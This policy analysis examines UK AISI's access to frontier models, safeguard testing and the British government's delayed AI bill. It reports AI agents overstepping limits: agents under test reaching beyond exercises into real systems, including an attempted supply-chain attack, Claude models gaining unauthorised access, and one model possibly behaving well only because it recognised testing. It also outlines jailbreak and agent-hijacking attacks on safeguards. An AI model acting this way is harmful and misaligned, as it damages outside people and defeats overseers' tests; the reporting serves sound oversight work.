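Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's workings and some power to change it. One example is log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probability of the dangerous answer from one request instead of estimating it from hundreds. This helps less with long answers, because a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways.

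Testers with grey-box access may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. This can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompting misses, so testers get a better estimate of the most the model could do. Fine-tuning access matters most for models that customers can fine-tune and for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

White-box access covers a model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs) and its gradients (how much the output would change if those numbers changed). Testers can use these to build stronger attacks or to look for internal signs that a model is lying. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying this on a closed frontier model. The evidence that white-box testing finds more problems comes from models with public weights.

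None of this requires a lab to hand over its weights, which the labs refused to do in 2023. A lab can keep the model on its own servers and let testers examine its internals through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. But a lab can close an interface, whereas testers who hold the weights can run any test they like for as long as they like.

Labs still have reason to be cautious. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and leaked notes on where a classifier fails would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with restricted accounts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. That argument is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, which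 shows only that they find shallow access worthwhile.

### What the lab tells the testers

Charnock and colleagues divide the information a lab can share into four kinds: training data, how the lab will deploy the model, its own test results, and its safeguards.

If testers know which hazardous subjects the training data included, they can guess what the model learned and aim their tests there. Otherwise, they may miss an ability they didn't think to check for. Labs guard this information closely, and Charnock and colleagues found none that had disclosed more than the most basic details. Deployment details include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the tools the model can use. A model that looks harmless in a chat window may be more dangerous once it can run code.

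A lab's internal results help outside testers spot errors in their own. OpenAI once told METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This suggested that METR had not missed anything OpenAI knew about, but METR could not check the claim. Full internal reports would let testers look for mistakes. They might also help with a problem that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in tests, but it may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

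UK AISI has been more successful in getting information about safeguards than any other kind of information. Testers who know how a filter works can attack its weak points and spend less time guessing.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1, AL2 and AL3), each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the lab tells them | Time | When it suits |
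|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, see its reasoning, use checkpoints and helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | Broad facts about training data, the system prompt, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Tool settings, detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
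| AL3 | Examine activations and gradients, inspect classifiers directly | Contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Cases where the decision to release depends on the results |

They regard AL1 as the minimum for frontier models under the EU code and AL2 as clearly within reach of today's labs. But AL1 requires more than its description as "black-box" access suggests. Evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, well below AL1's minimum time. UK AISI can't use the code to demand more access, since Britain is outside the EU.

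A single level can also hide a weakness on one dimension, and Charnock and colleagues accept that labs may mix levels. Some dimensions can partly make up for others. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples testers need, which helps when time is short, but a long technical file is of little use to testers who have five days to read it and run their tests. Other gaps remain whatever else the lab provides. For example, testers who can only send queries will struggle to find a backdoor even if they have the complete training data.

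### The published memoranda

The government has published a memorandum of understanding with each of the three labs that Sunak named in 2023. None of the memoranda mentions a number of days, a model version or a type of interface.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) has one clause about UK AISI, in which the government and Anthropic agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The clause does not promise access to any model. The rest covers online public services, scientific research, supply chains, start-ups and Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work and elsewhere in the economy.

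The agreement with OpenAI is more tentative. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, puts security last, after sections on AI use in government and business and on infrastructure. The parties agree to work together to understand and reduce risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI and setting up a programme to share technical information.

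Only Google DeepMind promised access to models in writing. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company will provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also exchange information with the institute about signs of faster AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum also covers education, a possible version of Google's Gemini for government departments, and automated laboratories.

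Sunak's phrase in 2023 was "early or priority access". The 2025 text keeps "priority" but drops "early", the word that referred to time. The same document promises British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools, where it plainly doesn't mean testing the tools before anyone else can use them. "Technical" may mean deeper access than an ordinary account gives, but the parties did not define it. Google DeepMind could probably satisfy this clause without giving UK AISI a model before launch.

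All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum lasts 36 months and states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts. The terms are also so loose that ministers would have trouble proving a lab had disregarded them.

On the day it published the Google DeepMind memorandum, the government announced a separate research agreement between the company and UK AISI. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and work on monitoring models' reasoning. The company's post, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds "proprietary models" to the list of what the two sides will share. It says the agreement extends their work from testing, which it dates to November 2023, into more basic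 research. The models Google shares for this research could be ones it has already released.

### The testing agreements themselves

The agreements that set the terms for testing do not appear to be public. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI refer to partnerships with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that already existed, and DSIT claimed in July 2026 to have "access agreements" with the major developers, which implies that written agreements exist. AISI's list of its posts up to 26 October 2026 includes reports on individual models and announcements of partnerships, among them one with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. It does not include the text of a testing agreement.

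Some of the unpublished terms may be binding. Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, though this is standard legal wording and does not prove that any exist. Because the terms are unpublished, outsiders can't check how much notice a lab has to give, whether the institute can ask for a helpful-only model, or what happens if a lab refuses.

The American institute's August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhat more specific. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they covered access to "major new models" before and after release. None of Britain's published memoranda has an equivalent clause. The NIST announcement did not define "major" or give a minimum number of days, so a lab could still have kept to these terms and allowed very little testing.

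Britain also had an interest in the American agreements. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and NIST said it would work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. Some of Britain's early access may therefore have depended on a lab's arrangements with Washington.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards on every dimension

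Because the agreements are unpublished, the best evidence about their terms comes from accounts of particular tests. One of the fullest accounts concerns the safeguards OpenAI built to stop its models from helping users make biological weapons. UK AISI's specialists in biosecurity and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) looked for universal jailbreaks, and in September 2025 OpenAI listed what it had given the institute for this work. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, dates the start of the work to May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings, and links it to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

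| Dimension | What UK AISI had | Nearest access level |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Work began roughly two months before ChatGPT Agent and three before GPT-5 | No level sets a lead time |
| Duration | A continuing project; number of days spent testing unknown | Probably meets the 20-day minimum |
| Version | Prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, selected protections switched off | AL1 |
| Interface | Queries, plus the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | AL1 |
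| Information on safeguards | Non-public design details and internal policy guidance on biological misuse | AL1, possibly higher |
| Information on training | None on OpenAI's list | Below AL1 |

Testers could switch off one protection at a time to find a weak filter that a stronger one would otherwise have hidden. They could see from the monitors' reasoning why an attack had succeeded or failed, and they learned from the internal policy guidance which answers OpenAI considered a breach.

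The testers were therefore well placed to judge the safeguards. They were much less able to say what the models had learned in training or whether the models had hidden behaviours, since OpenAI's list does not include fine-tuning, activations or training data. It is also unclear how closely the prototypes matched the safeguards OpenAI launched.

The list comes from OpenAI, and UK AISI has confirmed it only in general terms. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. Anthropic was giving the institute this access in the same month that it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after less than a week of outside testing. The contrast probably has more to do with the type of work than with differences between the labs. Testers can study safeguards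 over many months and several products, but they can test a new model only once it is nearly finished, when the launch date is close.

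## What labs gain from expert testing

The claimed technical benefit to labs of giving UK AISI access is that its testers find faults or measure dangers that the labs would have missed, found later or paid more to find. This is true only if the testers have skills or knowledge that the lab lacks, they report while the lab can still use the findings, and the lab acts on them. Even then, the lab gains little if someone else would have done the same work just as well.

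### Faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the British and American institutes. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence of what labs gain from expert testing, though each company chose what to include.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits UK AISI with more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Between May and August, UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between rounds. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to correct its policy enforcement, and some to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI did not say how many led to no change.

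UK AISI tested the whole product as well as the model's answers, which OpenAI found especially useful. The tests found configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and a real attacker who set off that many flags would probably have been banned.

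OpenAI had run more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, about three years of full-time work for one person. It did not say whether those tests had missed the faults that UK AISI reported, or whether it would have found them later. It says only that outside analysis helps it spot issues it "might otherwise miss".

OpenAI reports that in July 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI first judged that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer remotely and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

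The attack took expertise in both software security and AI, so it is good evidence that government testers can have skills a lab has not applied to its own product. It is weaker evidence about UK AISI in particular.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes it harder to divide the credit between the two institutes. Both tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests and built a system that automatically improved weak attacks until one worked. Anthropic patched some of the faults and improved its detection methods to address others.

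One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same type. Companies do not usually rebuild a working system over a trivial fault, so this is probably the strongest single case of a lab acting on a finding. Anthropic did not say which institute found the jailbreak. In a September release, the US agency NIST (2025) attributed the improvements at both labs to CAISI's work in partnership with UK AISI, but NIST had a reason to put its own institute first.

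Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that UK AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that labs had addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at "dozens", citing DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. These totals are a poor guide to severity, because a fault that forced a redesign counts the same as a minor configuration error.

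### How long it takes to defeat a safeguard

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by UK AISI in December 2025, measures progress by comparing how long the institute's expert testers took to find universal jailbreaks in two leading systems released six months apart. The testers used requests for help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known attack to jailbreak the earlier system. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

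This figure does not measure what UK AISI contributed, though ministers and officials like it. It compares only two systems, which may come from different companies, so it is not a test of one lab's safeguards before and after the institute's advice. UK AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much companies spend on defences and which products they choose to protect. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

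Good safeguards take work, and UK AISI can make that work more efficient by showing a lab where its defences fail. It can also compare the safeguards of competing labs. A lab would not normally show its rivals how its filters are designed, but several labs have shown UK AISI, and its testers bring their experience of each lab to the next.

The same results also show that the gain is limited. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers these attacks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Safeguards against biological misuse were much stronger than those for most other subjects. Fixing these faults mostly delays attackers, who need more skill and time, and gives the lab more chances to notice and ban the account.

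### Measuring capabilities in time

UK AISI also measures what models can do, using tests that are expensive to build. It has written more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, hard enough that experts with doctorates score 40–50%. It has also had some AI-written instructions tested in a real laboratory. In one comparison, the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for non-experts with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A lab that shares its model can get measurements like these without paying for the tests.

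The labs test for the same dangers themselves, though, and in their September 2025 accounts neither company describes a danger it had underestimated until UK AISI measured it. Anthropic came closest, writing that the institutes had helped it see where its assumptions about threats needed more evidence.

Charnock and colleagues point out that outside tests can correct mistakes in both directions. A lab may miss a dangerous ability, or it may overestimate one and restrict a product without good reason. Labs have a commercial interest in avoiding the second mistake, although they rarely mention this interest when they thank their testers.

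Short access limits what labs learn from capability testing more than what they learn from safeguard testing. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers who have a model for only a few days don't have time for this work, so they are more likely to tell the lab what it already knows.

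A later case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a finding reached the lab in time. On 28 September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, but UK AISI may have shared the result early enough for the company to use it before release.

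Findings that arrive after a model's release still have some value. A lab can change the filters on a closed model at any time, and Anthropic used faults that the institutes found both before and after release. But it is much harder to remove a dangerous ability from a model that customers already depend on.

### What a government can offer

Government staff with security clearances can read intelligence about who is trying to build weapons and what is stopping them. A private tester may know as much biology or computer science but not know which obstacle matters most to a real group. Anthropic credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how).

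Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a company cannot just hire someone to write it down. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic now runs the classifier on conversations with Claude and says early results suggest it works well. The company planned to share the method with other labs through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

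UK AISI's most visible link to the security services is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends British networks. In September 2025 the two published work on using the software industry's vulnerability-reporting methods for AI safeguards. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which specialists from both joined officials in using frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code. Benchmark scores do not necessarily predict success at finding real vulnerabilities, so a lab could learn from such sessions how its model performs on working systems, though the government benefits most.

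Finding the faults that OpenAI and Anthropic have described does not obviously require secret knowledge. Good private researchers could also use disguised requests and automated attacks, and find configuration errors. UK AISI's biologists could judge how dangerous an answer was, but OpenAI had also given them its own rules on biological misuse. If classified knowledge did lead to a finding, the parties probably could not publish it, so outsiders should expect little evidence of this advantage even if it exists. It is plausible but unproven that UK AISI has such an advantage.

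### METR, Apollo Research, CAISI and embedded evaluators

Labs already have outside testers other than UK AISI. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR as independent organisations that have evaluated its models. Non-profits and private firms can do much of the testing for deception and for the ability to complete long tasks alone. Apollo Research, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count among the British firms that have grown up around UK AISI, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception. It also had less than a week, so private testers do not necessarily get better terms than a government.

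A lab may prefer a non-profit for some sensitive work. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. METR has no regulator or police force behind it, which may make it easier for a company to open its records.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, is the closest substitute for UK AISI because it tests the same safeguards and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the US. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. CAISI currently has much less money than UK AISI, which has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the British government in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security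 Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). A lab that relied only on CAISI would probably get less testing, at least until CAISI's budget grew.

In a September 2026 essay calling on governments to "pace the frontier", Dario Amodei offered another alternative, committing Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI.

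Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the limits on UK AISI's work by following a model through training, instead of receiving it shortly before launch, and by seeing internal test results that labs rarely share. UK AISI's own staff might fill this role, but the pledges concern third parties in general and do not require a lab to choose a government. How much evaluators can find will depend on who appoints them, whether the lab can dismiss them and whether they can publish. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become less willing to embarrass it.

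### Staff time, delay and exposure

Safeguard testing takes a lot of engineers' time. OpenAI did "bespoke work" to open its systems to UK AISI, then built more custom versions as the results came in. Anthropic communicated daily with the institutes during critical phases. Neither company has published the hours or the cost, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the fixes were worth it. Both companies continued for months, and OpenAI credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements" in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This suggests the companies thought the fixes were worth it, although they also had political reasons to continue.

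Expert testing has seldom delayed a release because labs have given testers little time, which usually makes the tests less thorough. Work on safeguards avoids some of this conflict between testing thoroughly and launching on time, and OpenAI found that ongoing work could yield more than one-off tests before a launch.

Labs also expose unreleased models and the weak points of their defences. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely but list several ways that outside access could do harm. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a model version that has no safeguards. An honest one who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. UK AISI's experience with competing labs is useful but carries this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one member of staff to deal with evaluators, and using common standards so that each test does not need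 a new negotiation.

Testing also created a danger in July 2026, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs of its cyber tests and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, of an agent going beyond the limits of the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the 19 came from a sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July, which included an attempted supply-chain attack.

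The labs' models had caused trouble from a government test environment that the labs did not control, and UK AISI published an account of it. But the labs also learned how their models behaved with internet access and fewer restrictions, which they would want to know before a customer found out. UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and investigated why Mythos 5 acted as it did. Labs that share their next models have to trust that the tighter security is good enough.

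### Whether labs could buy the same tests

A sceptic could accept every documented fix and still argue that labs don't need UK AISI. Frontier labs employ many of the world's best machine-learning researchers and compete with the institute for staff. They can also pay security firms, run bug bounties (payments to members of the public who report faults) and commission biologists. Private testers work under contract, so the lab can set the timetable and keep the results confidential. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection that the global market for checking AI systems could reach $276 billion by 2030, and a market near that size would give labs plenty of choice.

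A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it, so the fact that UK AISI's tests are free is a weak reason for labs to rely on them. Anthropic regards bug bounties as a complement to expert teams, since the public sends in many varied reports while specialists find subtler faults. This shows that labs need experts, but those experts could be private.

Paying a tester changes the test, because the tester then has a contract to lose. UK AISI has no such contract, which makes its testing useful to a lab that wants to know how well its safeguards work, apart from the public credit the lab gets. UK AISI does still depend on the lab for access to the next model.

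Private firms also cannot offer access to classified knowledge on their own authority, and few of them will see the unreleased defences of several competing labs. UK AISI's advantages over private firms matter most for biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, and much less for ordinary product faults. CAISI shares most of these advantages, so for an American lab that already works with CAISI, working with UK AISI mainly adds a larger team, a second set of tests and different people looking for what the first group missed.

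## What labs gain in regulatory goodwill and reputation

A lab may have reasons to work with UK AISI that are unrelated to the quality of its testing. One is regulatory goodwill, a government's readiness to regulate a company less, consult it more or treat it more favourably because it cooperates. Another is reputation, the opinion that customers, staff, investors and the public have of the company. A lab can gain either without the other. If UK AISI tests a model and neither side announces it, ministers know about the cooperation but customers do not. Mentioning UK AISI in a launch announcement may reassure customers, but ministers learn nothing new from it.

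### How cooperation could buy lighter regulation

One argument is that labs can get lighter regulation by giving the government access to their models. In this account, labs want to avoid a law on frontier AI because they expect it to cost them money, slow them down or reduce their control. Ministers would pass one if they had no other way to see the models. Once labs let UK AISI test their models, ministers get much of what the law would have given them, so they delay it or drop it.

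The most direct evidence of the labs' motive comes from the US. In May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which drew on sources at the top AI companies, reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The sources also said that the labs wanted to get cyber-defence tools to defenders faster, so fear of regulation was not their only motive. Labs have mainly described the technical benefits of their work with UK AISI, but they would be unlikely to advertise political ones.

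Labs have something to lose from heavier rules. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulation for the British delays.

But not all labs want to avoid a law. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei set out principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. A company that already accepts outside testing could gain from a law that makes its rivals accept it too. Goodwill would help such a company mainly by giving it a chance to shape the law.

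### The promised bill, 2024 to August 2026

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had earlier argued that the law should compel developers to share their test results with the institute. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A bill was rumoured to be ready, but the speech did not name one.

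The bill then slipped repeatedly. In July 2025, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government had yet to keep its promise. *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece published the following spring, said that people had expected a draft at the end of 2024. Ministers had also signalled a consultation in late autumn 2025. Neither had appeared about 20 months after the speech.

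By early 2026 the government was defending the existing arrangement. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had promised to legislate for any gaps in the rules on AI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in February whether anyone had looked for those gaps, as her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole. In the same session, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Onwurah asked about putting UK AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan answered that the institute had unparalleled access to models and that he saw no reason to redesign it to improve that access.

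Narayan gave a fuller defence on 8 July, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that the institute had no power to obtain models. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States got models before release under a statute, and that Britain was the only country outside the United States to get them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited the skill of the state's testers and asked what the reason was for switching to another mechanism, but he did not rule out a statute.

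This is the clearest ministerial statement that voluntary access counts against legislation. No government has succeeded in getting models by statute, but few have tried, so the comparison with other countries is weak evidence about whether a statute would work. Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous", which could equally be an argument for a law.

In August he told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. He set no test for deciding when that had happened.

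### The government's position from September to November 2026

Pressure for a law grew after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. In September Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that his government had still made no progress on a bill and that members of the House of Lords were frustrated. Parliament's human rights committee had called for a new AI bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and his had no government backing.

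On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's autumn conference he was more dismissive, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan argued Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

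Lawyers doubted the copyright argument. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material usually risks a civil lawsuit and is unlikely to be prosecuted. The argument also has little bearing on the models UK AISI tests. Narayan had told MPs in July that none of the three companies trained its models in Britain, and British limits on training do not stop a company from training a model elsewhere and selling it in Britain.

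On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help explain and prevent AI-related cyber incidents, and that secondary legislation and consultation would follow. Smith read it much more broadly, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall within the bill if, for example,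 an energy company relied on its model. The secondary legislation will largely determine how far the power extends.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He proposed international guardrails that would keep humans in control of AI, make developers open about risks, let independent experts check them and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. He wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. The cyber bill was the only bill mentioned in the account of his plans in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Twelve days earlier the business committee had asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. So 28 months after the King's Speech, ministers had neither ruled out a frontier AI bill nor published or scheduled one.

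### Why the bill did not appear

The government's interest in economic growth is a strong rival explanation for its preference for light regulation. Ritchie and colleagues describe a House of Lords committee that judged existing regulation sufficient in 2018, and a government that by 2022 called its light-touch policy "pro-innovation". Labs promised access only in 2023, so access cannot have created this preference, though it may have helped preserve it. The government still has an economic reason for the preference. Narayan told MPs in July that AI growth zones, areas where the government speeds up planning and permits for data centres, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment.

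A wish to align with Washington would better explain Britain's reluctance to legislate in 2025 than in 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. A British bill that put duties on American companies would have been awkward then. In February 2026 Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was pulling it away from other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally and listed the other governments he had been meeting. By May, however, the White House was considering a vetting role, so a British law on testing would have been less out of step with American policy. Two months later, Narayan was still arguing against changing the British system.

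Lack of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation. The government found room in its Crime and Policing Bill to seek powers over AI chatbots, and in the cyber bill in October. It could also have held a consultation without using time in the chamber. Ministers may have worried more about a fight than about the timetable. Mondaq notes that AI and copyright dominated the last exchanges between the two Houses over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and a dedicated AI bill would probably have reopened that argument.

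Political attention also shifted away from AI. Britain got a new technology secretary in 2025 and a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in July 2026. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office.

Access is correlated with the lack of a bill, but the evidence does not show that one caused the other. Two ministers, Donelan in 2023 and Narayan in 2026, gave access as a reason for not legislating, which is stronger evidence of a link than the timing. But both were defending a decision that the government could have reached on economic grounds alone, and access was a convenient justification.

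The events of autumn 2026 also suggest that access was not the main reason ministers held back from a frontier AI bill. If it had been, the interruption to testing in September should have pushed them towards one, and it did not. The amendment to the cyber bill came after testing had resumed, and it dealt with the kind of hacking incident that had been widely reported since July. Cooperation did not protect the labs from the amendment, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated more than most.

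### What one cooperative lab can gain for itself

Lighter regulation gives any single company little incentive to cooperate because every lab gets it. Meta and xAI benefit from the lack of a UK AI bill as much as Anthropic does, although no public evidence shows that they gave UK AISI early access. To justify cooperating, a lab would need to expect a benefit its rivals would not get.

Commercial ties with the government are the obvious possible benefit to the labs, and their 2025 memoranda allow for many, such as a version of Gemini that may be made for government departments. Google DeepMind's memorandum rules out any advantage in bidding for contracts. This can prevent formal favouritism, but a company that works closely with a department will still learn what the department needs before its competitors do.

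The relationship became more valuable in October 2026, when the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* puts its backing at up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government. OpenAI committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic committed up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind offered research collaborations and said it would look to provide access to its models, but did not commit a specific sum.

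Most of the companies' £200 million consists of their own products. Credits let the lab's scientists use models without paying, and probably cost the companies less than their face value. The scientists may also build their tools around the models they get free. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs in July that firms hesitate to adopt AI for fear of being tied to something they cannot leave, and a public-interest laboratory could become tied in the same way. Using several rival suppliers should reduce that risk.

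The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from UK AISI, and the announcement does not make the credits conditional on how the institute treats the companies. But the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for UK AISI, is accepting up to two-thirds of a flagship project's resources from two companies whose biological safeguards UK AISI tests. Officials would know about this support if they had to publish an embarrassing finding about those safeguards.

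Cooperation may also bring access to decision-makers. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his Liaison Committee appearance and planned to speak to Altman. All three met Sunak in 2023. But a prime minister worried about AI would probably call the heads of the leading companies whether or not they let officials test their models.

Goodwill in one part of a government does not always carry over to another. Anthropic had worked with the American testing institute since 2024, but in early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. By May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation. Mythos's capability seems to have done more to restore the relationship than Anthropic's record of cooperation.

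### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford appeared before MPs in November 2023 as the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He later drew up the government's plan for AI and growth and advised the prime minister on AI. By 2026 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money, much of it on AI. His move to Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026.

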